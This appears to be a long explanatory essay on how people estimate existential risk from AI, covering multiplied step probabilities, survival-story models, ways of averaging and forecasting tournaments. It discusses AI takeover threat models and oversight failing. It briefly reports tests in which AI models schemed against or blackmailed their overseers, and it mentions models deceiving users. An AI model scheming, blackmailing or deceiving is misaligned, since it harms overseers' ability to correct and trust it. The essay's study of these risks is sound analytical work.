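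According to the reference entry *Multiple-Stage Fallacy*, the original 2% might have been reasonable, since the nomination surprised many people. The clearer mistake was to assume that a candidate who had survived four stages would still face even odds at the fifth. By then he was obviously stronger than Silver had thought.

People make two errors of this kind when they estimate a chain, and both push the total down. One is to shade every step toward the middle, because a figure like 95% feels overconfident. The effect compounds:

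| Probability of each step | Total for three steps | Total for six steps |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 86% | 74% |
| 80% | 51% | 26% |
| 65% | 27% | 7.5% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 1.6% |

Someone who believes each of six steps is 80% likely but writes 65% out of modesty lowers their estimate for the whole pathway from 26% to 7.5%. On a single question, the same adjustment would lower the estimate by only 15 percentage points.

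The other error is failing to update on the earlier steps. Suppose a forecaster doesn't know whether governments and companies handle dangerous technology well, and thinks both possibilities are equally likely. If they handle it well, each of three steps toward disaster has a 30% chance. If they don't, each has a 90% chance. Taken alone, each step is 60% likely, and multiplying these figures gives 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 21.6%. But if the first step happens, governments and companies probably handle the technology badly, so the chance of the second step rises to 75%. If that happens too, the chance of the third rises to 84%. The correct probability of all three is 0.6 × 0.75 × 0.84 = 37.8%. A forecaster who knows the rule about conditional probabilities can still make this error, because people change their minds much less when they imagine a surprise than when they experience one.

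Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, suspects that these errors produced most of Carlsmith's answer. If people try to look reasonably uncertain about every step, he argues, six steps will come out near 1.5% and three steps near 12.5%, whatever the subject. Carlsmith's 5% falls between the two. However, Carlsmith's three-step version of the argument, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, also comes to about 5%. This is only weak evidence against Soares, because Carlsmith deliberately made the two versions consistent.

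A better test is to look at people who gave a second figure for the same risk. Some did so in their reviews, and Garfinkel did so in the discussion under *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

| | Product of the six steps | Second figure |
|---|---|---|
| Soares | 69% | 77%, from three steps |
| Kokotajlo | 44% | 65%, overall |
| Superforecasters | 0.2% | 1%, overall |
| Garfinkel | 0.4% | "a couple percent", his guess at what he would have predicted |

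The product is lower than the direct estimate in all four cases, by a factor of about five in the last two rows. That fits the criticism, but some cases are stronger evidence than others. Kokotajlo raised his overall figure partly because he already believed the fallacy was real. The superforecasters' product was calculated by multiplying their medians, which may not give the median of their individual totals. A lower number also isn't necessarily less accurate, since a direct guess can be too high if the forecaster overlooks a necessary step.

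### In defense of multiplying

Carlsmith replied to Soares that some arguments require more separate things to be true than others. If somebody predicts that you will win the lottery and soon afterward be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, you should multiply some small numbers. Asking for a single probability instead would leave the prediction just as demanding, but make it easier to overlook one of the events it requires. In the comments on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith makes the same point about AI, saying that failing to break a claim into steps can hide how much has to go wrong. A forecaster in that discussion adds that people tend to overestimate the chance of dramatic geopolitical events, and that asking about the intermediate steps usually lowers their estimates. The longest chain that forecaster could remember using had four steps.

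Jeff Kaufman defends the method in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*. Yudkowsky had used Kaufman's estimate for cryonics (freezing people in the hope of reviving them later) as an egregious example of the fallacy. Kaufman answers that he did make each step conditional on the earlier ones, and that two examples are too few to condemn a method that businesses use all the time. To predict how many website visitors will become customers, for example, a company estimates the fraction who get through each stage and multiplies. He says that in his experience this works much better than guessing the overall rate. It's a fair defense of the arithmetic, but companies can measure how many people get through each stage and correct their estimates, which nobody can do for the disempowerment of humanity.

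Carlsmith's most constructive suggestion in the exchange with Soares is to make whatever links the steps a separate premise. In Trump's case, he suggests first asking how likely it was that Trump was a really effective campaigner, then how likely Trump was to win if he was. For AI, the linking factors could include a fast takeoff or a generally incompetent civilization. The calculation with good and bad institutions uses this method, and it gets the right answer without anyone having to imagine three surprises in a row.

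Soares also objects that Carlsmith chose which outcome would require every step to hold. He offers an alternative chain in which humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the alignment problem is fairly easy and the research culture is competent. Someone trying to be reasonable might give these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, for a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith's chain implies about 95%. Soares doesn't endorse the three figures, but they show that moderate-looking probabilities can make either survival or catastrophe seem unlikely.

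We can settle this by asking which steps are necessary. Carlsmith points out that humanity might survive even if not all three of Soares's conditions hold, for example if a mediocre research community faced an easy problem. His own chain does better, because its last three premises are part of almost any story in which power-seeking AI causes an existential catastrophe. His premises about incentives and alignment difficulty are less necessary, since a lab might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, or fail to align one even though alignment was easy. Carlsmith doubts that such cases make up more than half of the risk. If they made up half, his 5% would become 10%, before counting pathways that don't involve power-seeking.

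### Assumptions inside a step

Merging steps avoids the multiple-stage fallacy, but it can lead to the opposite error, in which the forecaster notices only one of several assumptions in a single step. Carlsmith's third premise is easy to misread as "alignment is hard", and many people would give that 70%. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) treats situational awareness, misaligned goals and power-seeking as separate claims within the argument. To use invented numbers, suppose there is a 95% chance that systems understand their situation, a 70% chance that they then develop goals nobody intended, a 70% chance that those goals lead them to seek power, and a 70% chance that they still look attractive to deploy. The product is 33%, less than half of the original 70%.

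The assumption about power-seeking matters a lot, because a system with odd goals is much easier to correct if it doesn't seek power. The usual argument for the assumption is the instrumental convergence thesis. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* challenges the mathematical results that others have offered in support of that thesis, and his review of Carlsmith asked for a more positive case. This helps to explain his 0.1% estimate. A reviewer who took the assumption for granted could judge the same premise by considering only whether engineers are competent.

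Among the other reviewers, Nanda wanted a separate step for warning shots, meaning smaller AI accidents that might prompt governments and companies to act. Levinstein wanted more attention to the balance of power between aligned and misaligned systems, since aligned ones could help people fight back. The fourth and fifth premises already cover both questions, but a forecaster who overlooks these questions will assume answers to them without noticing.

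Hidden details can also make a step more likely than it looks. Lifland argued that Carlsmith's framing encourages people to picture one AI system, even though safety requires that no developer anywhere deploys a dangerous one. If 20 developers each have an independent 5% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Someone who pictured a single developer would have said 5%. The true figure is probably between the two, because developers copy one another's methods and tend to make the same mistakes.

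### A different way to divide the problem

In a 2023 talk at EA Global, an effective altruism conference, the researcher Katja Grace reached a higher number by a route that has almost no steps in common with Carlsmith's. Her question was how much of the world's thinking, which she calls cognitive labor, will go toward bad futures and how much toward good ones. She expected AI to produce far more of it than people do, so she ignored the human contribution and divided up the rest with some openly made-up figures:

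- 28% of AI thinking happens in agents, meaning systems with goals of their own.
- Agents can spend half of their own thinking on those goals, and the rest goes on the work people want from them.
- Agents also gain control of 20% of the thinking done by AI systems that aren't agents.
- Half of the agents' goals are bad.

The agents' own contribution to bad goals is 28% × 50% × 50% = 7%. What they take from other systems adds 72% × 20% × 50% = 7.2%, for a total of about 14%. This is the average share of thinking that goes to bad goals, not the probability of disaster. Bad goals could get 14% of the thinking in every possible future, in which case they might never prevail, or all of it in one future out of seven.

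Grace therefore built a second model that let the quantities vary and included a guess at how much thinking goes toward good futures. In 27% of the model's worlds, more thinking went toward bad goals than good ones. She then reduced this to about 18%, because agents with different bad goals would work against one another, and because thinking isn't the only resource that matters. For instance, if people own the AI systems and keep the money the systems earn, smart systems won't necessarily accumulate power. Adding other scenarios brought her overall figure to 19%, which she said might change the next day.

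Grace's 18% and Carlsmith's 5% don't directly conflict, since hers has no deadline and his stops at 2070. She also treats as a matter of degree some things he treats as yes or no. In his chain, the risk disappears if incentives for APS systems are weak, while in hers, fewer agents means a smaller share for bad goals. She has no separate step for a trillion dollars of damage or for people's response to it, which is where the superforecasters found most of their reassurance. She acknowledged that she was probably committing the multiple-stage fallacy too, and guessed that this was fine.

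### Auditing a chain

To check that a step's probability is conditional on all the earlier steps, it helps to describe the world in which they have happened. Once Carlsmith's fifth premise holds, power-seeking AI systems have already done more than a trillion dollars of damage, and any earlier warnings weren't enough to prevent it. Many people would raise their estimate of disempowerment after picturing this, but the estimate could also go down. Carlsmith told Soares that if a rogue AI killed 50 million people and the world barely managed to stop it, he could imagine research bans and countries threatening to bomb one another's computing clusters. Soares thinks such a narrow escape is unlikely and expects society to waste most warnings, as he thinks it did with the coronavirus pandemic. An auditor should check whether the reasoning behind the 40% addresses how society would respond to the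 damage, and be suspicious if the forecaster would have given the same number without the earlier premises.

The next check is to divide the argument into different steps and see whether the total stays about the same. Carlsmith's last three premises multiply to about 25%, while the single step that replaces them in his short version is given 20%. His second and third premises multiply to 32%, and their replacement is given 35%. These differences are small and partly cancel out. Garfinkel's steps multiply to 0.4%, while his intuitive estimate was a couple of percent. This fivefold gap is more useful for checking the estimate, because it means that either some of his step probabilities are too low or his intuition skipped a step.

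This works best if the forecaster writes down a direct estimate first, then estimates the two sets of steps on different days without looking back at earlier answers. Otherwise it's easy to adjust the numbers until they match. Padding the pathway with unnecessary steps can also distort the total. Ten extra steps at 99% each would lower it by about a tenth, even if they only ruled out remote possibilities such as the universe ending first. Any step that nobody seriously doubts can be merged into its neighbor, as long as the assumption stays in the wording.

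## Combining pathways and carrying uncertainty through

Carlsmith's chain covers one pathway, so an overall estimate has to combine it with the others. The estimate should also reflect how unsure the forecaster is about each step. How forecasters combine the pathways and account for uncertainty can change the total tenfold, even if their views about AI stay the same.

### Survival as the narrow target

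Nate Soares thinks that a chain of steps toward disaster gets the structure backward. He puts the chance of ruin from misaligned AGI above 90% "in our lifetimes", because in his view it is survival that requires many things to go right. His list has three parts:

- The state of the world has to allow a good outcome. A workable plan for using AGI safely has to exist, and a leading developer has to adopt it and have enough time to carry it out.
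- Alignment research has to succeed. Researchers have to notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it, and do much of the work without a real AGI to study.
- The developer has to function well under pressure. Its staff have to tell real solutions from fake ones, heed warning signs and keep the technology from leaking.

This argument is disjunctive, because a failure in any one part is enough for ruin. Soares knows that it looks like the multiple-stage fallacy in reverse. He agrees that the requirements are correlated, because a competent civilization would probably meet most of them. However many requirements he lists, the chance of survival therefore can't fall below the chance that humanity handles AGI much more competently than he expects. He thinks that chance is small. He also concedes that very good technical solutions might make up for poor teamwork or poor coordination. That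 matters more than he suggests, because it means that failing one of those requirements might not be enough for ruin.

One reader objected that the list assumes a misaligned AGI would defeat humanity. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) offers some support for that assumption. Its argument is also disjunctive, since an AGI that is good at science and engineering could quickly outperform people through any one of several advantages, such as speed or mathematical ability. But an AGI that is better than people at science might still be unable to take over the world. The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's argument gave disempowerment only a 5% chance even after AI systems had done a trillion dollars of damage.

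### Four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories* (2025), also start from survival, but they treat any one of four routes as enough, so humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. They look ahead a few thousand years and use "destroyed" broadly, to cover extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. A world governed by AI systems in which people kept a good deal of personal freedom would count as survival.

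| Survival story | Why humanity survives | Main objections |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful | AI can help to improve AI; millions of merely human-level systems might be dangerous enough |
| Cultural plateau | humanity bans the research | little agreement about the danger; large rewards for continuing; no country can end the race alone |
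| Alignment | powerful AI systems have no goal that leads them to destroy humanity | AI and people compete for resources and control; current training methods are weak |
| Oversight | people detect and disable any system that does have such a goal | every safeguard depends on something fallible; small risks add up over time |

Some people who expect AI progress to plateau for technical reasons argue that larger language models won't learn to plan, or that developers will run out of training data. Cappelen and colleagues answer that such obstacles would last decades, not millennia. Today's AI agents have also made the claim about planning outdated.

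A ban seems most likely after an accident. The Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships, and nuclear accidents made it much harder to build reactors. But no government has banned cars, even though air pollution kills about 7 million people a year and cars kill more than 1 million. This argument complicates safety work, because a safety device that prevents an AI system from destroying a city in 2030 may also prevent the ban that would have stopped a much more dangerous system in 2040. Cappelen and colleagues don't suggest causing accidents, but they want people to be ready to push for a ban when an accident happens.

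Alignment requires less than its name suggests, because an AI that cared only about mathematics and left people alone would be safe enough. That safety might not last, because developers would go back to work on systems they could use. Rory Svarc objects that conflicting goals needn't lead to destruction, since countries have conflicting goals and rarely annihilate one another. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply that countries deter each other because their power is roughly comparable, which wouldn't be true of people and a superintelligence. They also cite tests in which AI models schemed against their overseers or tried to blackmail them. Those tests show that alignment is unsolved, but they are weaker evidence about whether a future failure would be fatal.

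The objection to oversight is mostly that small annual risks add up. A constant 0.1% risk each year becomes a 63% risk over a thousand years, and keeping that total below 5% would require an annual risk of about 1 in 20,000. If the risk instead started at 0.1% a year and halved every decade, the total would level off at about 2%. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety would improve so steadily, because each new capability could raise the risk again for a while.

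### What the survival stories add up to

To get a total, Cappelen and colleagues multiply the chances that each story fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. They illustrate this with five imaginary forecasters:

| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
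| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

Cappelen and colleagues reject the strong optimist's figures and conclude that the risk is at least about 5%. If the two plateaus together have at most an 80% chance of saving humanity, alignment and oversight must work more than 75% of the time in the remaining futures to keep the total risk below 5%, since 20% × 25% = 5%. They think it takes a lot of confidence to claim a success rate that high. But someone impressed by the behavior of current models could reasonably put it at 80%, and the objections in the table aren't precise enough to rule that out.

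*What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025) argues that the moderate optimist's 50% for oversight doesn't properly account for alignment having failed. People would probably use AI to oversee AI, which works only if the overseeing AI is aligned. If half of that 50% depends on aligned AI, oversight has a 25% chance of success once alignment has failed, and the total risk rises from 6.25% to 9.4%. Grossi then counts a research ban as another form of oversight, which leaves a third of the original 50% and raises the total risk to 10.4%.

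These corrections depend on how Grossi divides oversight into types. If one type needed aligned AI and three didn't, and all four were equally likely, the total would be only 7.8%. A forecaster who had already accounted for the failure of alignment when choosing 50% wouldn't need a correction.

The list of stories may also be incomplete. Dung's commentary *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe* describes a future with many superhuman AI systems, some or all misaligned, in which none can take over because the others would stop it. If this fifth story had a 30% chance of success after the other four had failed, the moderate optimist's total would fall from 6.25% to 4.4%. Cappelen and colleagues are happy to add it but warn that the AI systems might fight instead of bargaining, or that even one misaligned system might be able to destroy humanity easily.

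Dung concludes that survival stories give an upper bound on the risk, because a forecaster who misses one will overestimate it. Chains like Carlsmith's give a lower bound, because they leave out other routes to disaster. Cappelen and colleagues agree in principle but doubt that they have missed much. They compare their method to predicting whether a friend will come to a party by listing the obvious reasons to stay away, such as illness or a better party. If the friend doesn't come, the reason is probably on the list. But people can list those reasons because they have seen many guests miss parties, and nobody has seen a civilization survive superintelligence.

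The bounds are also only as reliable as the probabilities they are based on. Using Carlsmith's original 5% as the lower bound and the moderate optimist's 6.25% as the upper bound gives a very narrow range, but Carlsmith's later estimate of more than 10% is above it. Dung sees such conflicts as useful because they show that at least one estimate is wrong. Part of this conflict could come from different definitions, since Carlsmith counts some losses of control that Cappelen and colleagues don't.

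### How framing sets the result

Suppose a disaster requires six steps, each with a 70% chance given the ones before it. The chance of disaster is 0.7⁶, or about 12%. Now suppose instead that survival requires six safeguards to hold, each with a 70% chance given that the previous ones have held. The chance of survival is about 12%, so the chance of disaster is about 88%. A forecaster who answers "probably, 70%" to every question will therefore seem fairly optimistic when asked about steps to disaster and very pessimistic when asked about safeguards.

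Asking about survival instead of disaster doesn't by itself produce the higher figure. Soares and Cappelen and colleagues both ask about survival, but Soares requires everything on his list to go right, while they need only one story to succeed. The two views are easier to reconcile than they look, because most of Soares's requirements describe what it would take for the alignment story to work. A more realistic model has several routes to survival, each with its own requirements. With six independent conditions at 70% each, the result depends on how they are grouped:

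| What survival requires | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| all six conditions | 88% |
| either of two routes, with three conditions each | 43% |
| any of three routes, with two conditions each | 13% |
| any one condition | 0.07% |

A forecaster can find out which row is closest to the truth by supposing that one condition fails while the others hold, and asking whether disaster would follow. For example, Soares wants developers to keep their technology from leaking. A leak might do little harm if alignment turned out to be easy, so secrecy isn't necessary in every future. But every developer needs to be cautious if a single misaligned system could overpower everyone.

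Records of smaller failures could also help show whether every safeguard is necessary or whether safeguards back one another up. If every safeguard is necessary, each failure should lead to harm, but if they back one another up, most failures should be harmless. A developer could count how often a model tried to deceive its users and how often monitoring caught it in time. The results would be most informative about systems that people can still overpower, since a much stronger system might defeat several safeguards at once. Evidence about the speed of AI progress is also relevant, because backups are more useful when people have time to notice that the first safeguard has failed.

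### Adding catastrophes other than loss of control

Soares and Carlsmith both leave misuse out of their estimates. A 2023 LessWrong post tries to cover what they omit. Its 26% total for AGI-related catastrophe, used earlier as an example of adding probabilities, assumes that AGI arrives by 2070. The post derives this total from forecasts on the website Metaculus and a model of when AGI will arrive, then divides it among kinds of catastrophe.

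To do this, they built a tree with four questions: how intense competition is, how fast AI improves after AGI, whether one system or several lead, and whether the AGI is misaligned. All the probabilities in the tree assume that a catastrophe happens. For example, they give intense competition a 60% chance, and a fast takeoff a 50% chance if competition is intense and 30% if it is mild. For each of the tree's 16 endings, they estimated how likely the catastrophe was to come from loss of control, and whether humanity would recover.

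| Share of AGI-related catastrophes | Loss of control | Other causes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential | 22% | 23% | 45% |
| Recoverable | 13% | 42% | 55% |
| Total | 35% | 65% | 100% |

Multiplying the top row by 26% gives an existential risk of 5.7% from loss of control and 6.0% from other causes, such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war. On these figures, counting only loss of control would miss about half of the existential risk. The 11.7% total assumes that AGI arrives by 2070. Multiplying it by the estimated 65% chance of that gives about 7.6%.

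Because the total probability is fixed in advance, adding another kind of catastrophe takes probability from the existing ones instead of raising the total. But the tree can't be used to check whether the total is right. The writers acknowledge that they don't know how the Metaculus forecasters reached their answers. One commenter questioned whether a pandemic made with AI would call for different defenses from other pandemics, and pointed out that the model leaves out cyberattacks.

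Policy changes can also affect a combined estimate in unexpected ways. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) points out that a measure against one scenario may make another worse. Restricting access to powerful models could reduce misuse, but it could also concentrate power in the hands of the people who keep access. In an invented example, a restriction cuts the risk from misuse from 4% to 2% but raises the risk of a power grab from 2% to 3%. If the two outcomes can't both happen, the combined risk falls by only one percentage point. Grossi describes a similar problem with bans. If a ban slows safety research and then fails, people may have to oversee a powerful AI with outdated methods.

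### Sampling the uncertainty

The calculations so far use one number for each step, but most people are unsure of their numbers. Alex Bates, who has a background in health economics, tried to account for this uncertainty in a 2022 essay for a contest run by the Future Fund, a grantmaker. He surveyed 42 readers of Astral Codex Ten, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, 14 of whom described themselves as at least marginally expert. The questions followed Carlsmith's steps but dropped the 2070 deadline and separated an out-of-control AGI from one that people deliberately misuse.

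Multiplying the average answers for the steps gave an 18.7% risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI. Bates then had a computer draw one person's answer at random for each step, multiply the answers and repeat this 5,000 times. He borrowed this method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why we see no sign of alien civilizations. About 51% of the results were below 3%, while about 5% were 50% or higher. From this, he claims that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%.

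The results cluster at the low end because a low estimate reduces the product by more than a high estimate can offset. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% multiply to about 1.3%, even if the sixth step is certain.

Bates's headline figure of 1.6% is the geometric mean of the odds across 5,000 results. Calculating it means converting each probability to odds (20% becomes 1 to 4, or 0.25), multiplying all the odds together, taking the 5,000th root, and converting back to a probability. The ordinary average (arithmetic mean) of the same results is about 9.6%, about six times as high.

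### Which average to bet on

One reader argued that only the arithmetic mean gives a sensible probability for betting. Suppose the chance of winning a bet is either 1% or 49%, with equal probability, and the bettor gains $80 for a win and loses $20 otherwise. The arithmetic mean is 25%, so the expected gain is 25% × $80 − 75% × $20 = $5. The geometric mean of the odds gives only about 9%, so someone who used it would expect to lose money and turn the bet down.

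Bates replied that he had only a weak preference for the geometric mean, and that neither average was a good substitute for the full distribution because a plan made for the average may fit no actual case. The distribution does contain useful information, but that doesn't justify using 1.6% as the probability of catastrophe. Bates describes his results as possible worlds with different levels of risk, and the probability of an event across possible worlds is the arithmetic mean of its probabilities in those worlds. There are reasonable arguments for using the geometric mean of odds when combining several people's forecasts of the same event, but that is a different problem.

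A smaller example shows how much the averages can differ. Suppose catastrophe requires three steps, and each step's probability is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. If the three are independent, there are eight equally likely combinations:

| Steps at 90% | Combinations | Chance of catastrophe in each |
|---|---|---|
| three | 1 | 72.9% |
| two | 3 | 8.1% |
| one | 3 | 0.9% |
| none | 1 | 0.1% |

The arithmetic mean of the eight results is (72.9 + 3 × 8.1 + 3 × 0.9 + 0.1) ÷ 8 = 12.5%. The geometric mean, the eighth root of their product, is 2.7%. The arithmetic mean gives the expected number of catastrophes: if 1,000 planets faced these steps, about 125 would suffer one, not 27. Yet half of the planets would have a risk below 1%.

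Now suppose the three steps are either all at 90% or all at 10%, which could happen if one fact, such as how competent governments and companies are, determines all of them. The arithmetic mean nearly triples, to (72.9% + 0.1%) ÷ 2 = 36.5%. The geometric mean stays at 2.7%, because it depends only on the average of each step's logarithm, not on whether high values occur together.

This matters for Bates's survey because his method mixes answers from different respondents. One simulated forecaster might combine an optimist's view of alignment with a pessimist's view of containment, even if no real respondent held both. When he multiplied each person's own answers instead, the arithmetic mean rose from about 9.6% to 17.3%, close to the 18.7% he started with. The geometric mean of the odds rose from 1.6% to 2.3%. Bates thought an error of this size was tolerable when people don't know the answer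 to within a factor of ten. But most of the fall in the arithmetic mean came from mixing the answers, not from the respondents' uncertainty.

The finding that low risk is more likely than not also depends on modelling catastrophe as a chain of steps that must all happen. Suppose instead that survival requires three safeguards to hold, and each is equally likely to have a 10% or a 90% chance of holding. Half of the combinations then have a risk of catastrophe above 99%, and the arithmetic mean is 87.5%. Another reader made this objection, and Bates agreed that he had not tested other structures properly.

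### When a range is more faithful than a number

A probability of a probability can seem pointless, because a single bet depends only on the average. Someone who gives a 40% chance that an event has a 70% probability, and a 60% chance that it has a 45% probability, should bet as if the probability were 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 45% = 55%.

A single number doesn't show how much the estimate would change with new evidence. In the three-step example, someone who knows that each step has a 50% chance would also put the risk at 12.5%, and research into the first step's probability would be of no use to them because it couldn't change their estimate. The same research would be very useful to someone who is unsure whether each step's probability is 10% or 90%. Learning the true figure for the first step would change their total from 12.5% to either 2.5% or 22.5% if the steps are independent, and from 36.5%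 to either 0.1% or 72.9% if they move together.

Bates therefore wants funders to spend more on finding out whether we live in a low-risk or a high-risk world, and to prepare a strategy for each. In his survey, one of the best clues was whether people could contain an AGI that was trying to gain power over them. Self-described experts put the chance that containment would fail at about three in four, while the other respondents put it at about one in two.

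These examples assume that the forecaster can say how likely each possibility is. Sometimes the forecaster has no good basis for doing so, such as when experts can't agree whether one safeguard is enough or all of them are necessary. A set of probabilities, which philosophers call an imprecise probability, may then describe the forecaster's beliefs better than an average would. Reporting 0.1% and 72.9% as two separate possibilities is also more informative than reporting a range from 0.1% to 72.9%, which suggests that the forecaster takes 30% just as seriously.

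Multiplying ranges can exaggerate the uncertainty. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a hesitant pessimist who gives each of four survival stories a 5% to 25% chance. The risk of destruction is then between 32% and 81%. (They give the lower figure as 24%, which is 0.75 to the fifth power instead of the fourth.) The ends of this range require all four chances to be at their highest or all four at their lowest, which is much less likely if the chances are unrelated.

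Grossi argues that even a range may have no basis, because nobody knows how many survival stories are missing. Adding an unknown story with a 50% chance of success halves the moderate optimist's 6.25% to 3.1%. Splitting that story into four, each with a 50% chance, lowers the total to 0.39%. The second step isn't compelling, because someone who gives all unknown stories together a 50% chance has no reason to raise that chance just because there are four of them. But nothing in the model supports the 50% itself. Grossi suggests stating the condition explicitly, for example that the risk is 6.25% if no important survival story is missing.

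A range of probabilities may not be enough to decide what to do. A bet that wins $80 or loses $20 is worth taking if the chance of winning is above 20%. Someone who says only that the chance is between 1% and 49% can't tell whether to take it, and needs another rule, such as preparing for the worst case.

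## Collecting forecasts from experts, superforecasters and AI models

Bates's range of possible risks came from the 42 people who chose to answer his survey. A different 42 people might have given him a very different range, no matter how he combined their answers. Elicitation means using a structured procedure to obtain probabilities from people or AI models. Its results depend on who takes part, how the questions are worded, whether forecasters see one another's reasoning, and how the organizers reward them and summarize their answers.

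### Finding forecasters and wording the questions

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the largest forecasting tournament on existential risk, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. It included 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. The institute's research director, Ezra Karger, describes the recruitment in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). The organizers wrote to people in universities, companies and think tanks and asked their contacts to pass the invitation on. About 500 people applied, and research assistants decided which of them counted as experts on AI, biological risks, climate change or nuclear risk.

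Karger calls the participants a convenience sample of people willing to spend four months on forecasts, and doesn't claim that they represent experts in general. An AI researcher who finds talk of extinction silly probably had less reason to apply. That would push the experts' estimates up, though it's hard to say by how much.

The wording of a question can have an even larger effect. The institute also asked several hundred members of the public how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100, and their median estimate was 2%. When it went back to the same people and showed them the true probabilities of eight or ten unlikely events, their median fell to 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower.

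Karger's explanation is that people rarely deal with very small probabilities and use "2%" for anything that seems unlikely. He mentions Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who called herself an optimist about AI and put the chance of extinction at about 15%. Reference probabilities can correct such errors. In the interview, Luisa Rodriguez first guessed that fewer than one American in a million dies from a bee or wasp sting. After Karger told her that lightning kills about 1 in 300,000, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000, close to the true figure of around 1 in 50,000.

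But reference probabilities can also pull people toward the numbers on the list. When the researchers removed the lowest ones, several people chose the new lowest. They may have meant only that extinction was as unlikely as anything could be. If so, neither 1 in 30 million nor 2% was a considered estimate. As of 2024, the institute hadn't tried this with superforecasters or experts, so nobody knew how much their answers would have changed.

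### Exchanging reasons

The Delphi method, which Saeri and colleagues used, limits how forecasters interact. Forecasters are anonymous, which makes it easier for them to respond to an argument without worrying about who made it. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) credits the method with establishing the core principles of structured elicitation.

The 2022 tournament allowed much more debate. Forecasters gave their first answers in private, then worked in teams on an online platform. Over four stages, they revised their forecasts and wrote up the main arguments on each side. Teammates voted on who gave the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners received cash prizes.

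Karger read many of these discussions as they happened. In the good ones, somebody pointed out a fact that another person had forgotten, and that person changed their forecast. In one type of unproductive exchange, an expert would cite the estimates in a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, and a superforecaster would reply that this was just one philosopher's opinion.

### Paying for accuracy when nobody can collect

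Organizers can reward accurate forecasts with a proper scoring rule, which gives forecasters the best expected score when they report what they believe. One such rule sets the penalty at the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believes an event has a 10% chance, and says so, expects a penalty of 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09. Reporting 30% would raise the expected penalty to 0.13, and reporting 1% would raise it to about 0.098. In 2022, the tournament's organizers set money aside to pay for accuracy on short-term questions in 2024 and 2030.

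Paying forecasters for accuracy doesn't work for extinction, because a forecaster who gets paid only if humanity survives does best by reporting 0%, whatever they believe. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) points out that even for lesser disasters, feedback on accuracy comes slowly and it's hard to find short-term questions that stand in for the long-term ones.

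The organizers therefore used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other people's forecasts. Each forecaster gave their own probability, then predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say. The organizers hoped that forecasters would have to think carefully about the evidence to predict what other careful people would conclude. An earlier test gave 1,500 members of the public questions that resolved quickly. One group earned money for accuracy, another for predicting superforecasters' answers, and a third had no incentive. The first two groups were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the third.

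On a question like extinction, reciprocal scoring can reward forecasters for giving a probability they don't believe. Someone who thinks the risk is 30%, but expects superforecasters to say 0.4%, earns the most by writing 0.4%. The organizers therefore asked for each forecaster's own probability in a separate question with no money attached, and the tournament's main results come from that question.

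The people who were best at predicting others' forecasts were less worried about AI, according to Hadshar, who wrote up the tournament's AI results with the institute. The 16 superforecasters in the top fifth on this measure gave a median probability of 0.088% for human extinction caused by AI by 2100, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. The top fifth of AI experts, which was only five people, gave a median of 0.24%, compared with 3% for all AI experts.

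If people with this skill also predict the distant future more accurately, the lower figures deserve more weight. But high scores could be linked to low estimates even if the low estimates were wrong. Superforecasters scored higher than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, and many of them had discussed forecasts with each other before. People also tend to assume that others think as they do, so anyone whose own estimate is close to the superforecasters' low median will find that median easier to guess.

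### What the tournament found

These are the final medians for AI:

| Outcome and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction included any fall in the population below 5,000. The experts' median probability of a catastrophe by 2100 was about six times the superforecasters', and their median for extinction was about eight times as high.

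The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100 (4% versus 2.13%) but much less likely to cause extinction (0.074% versus 0.38%). That makes sense if a nuclear war would almost always leave survivors, while an AI system might go on to kill them. Forecasters who were skeptical of extinction from AI argued that millions of people live in remote places and that an AI would gain little by hunting them down, but others replied that an AI might need to succeed only once.

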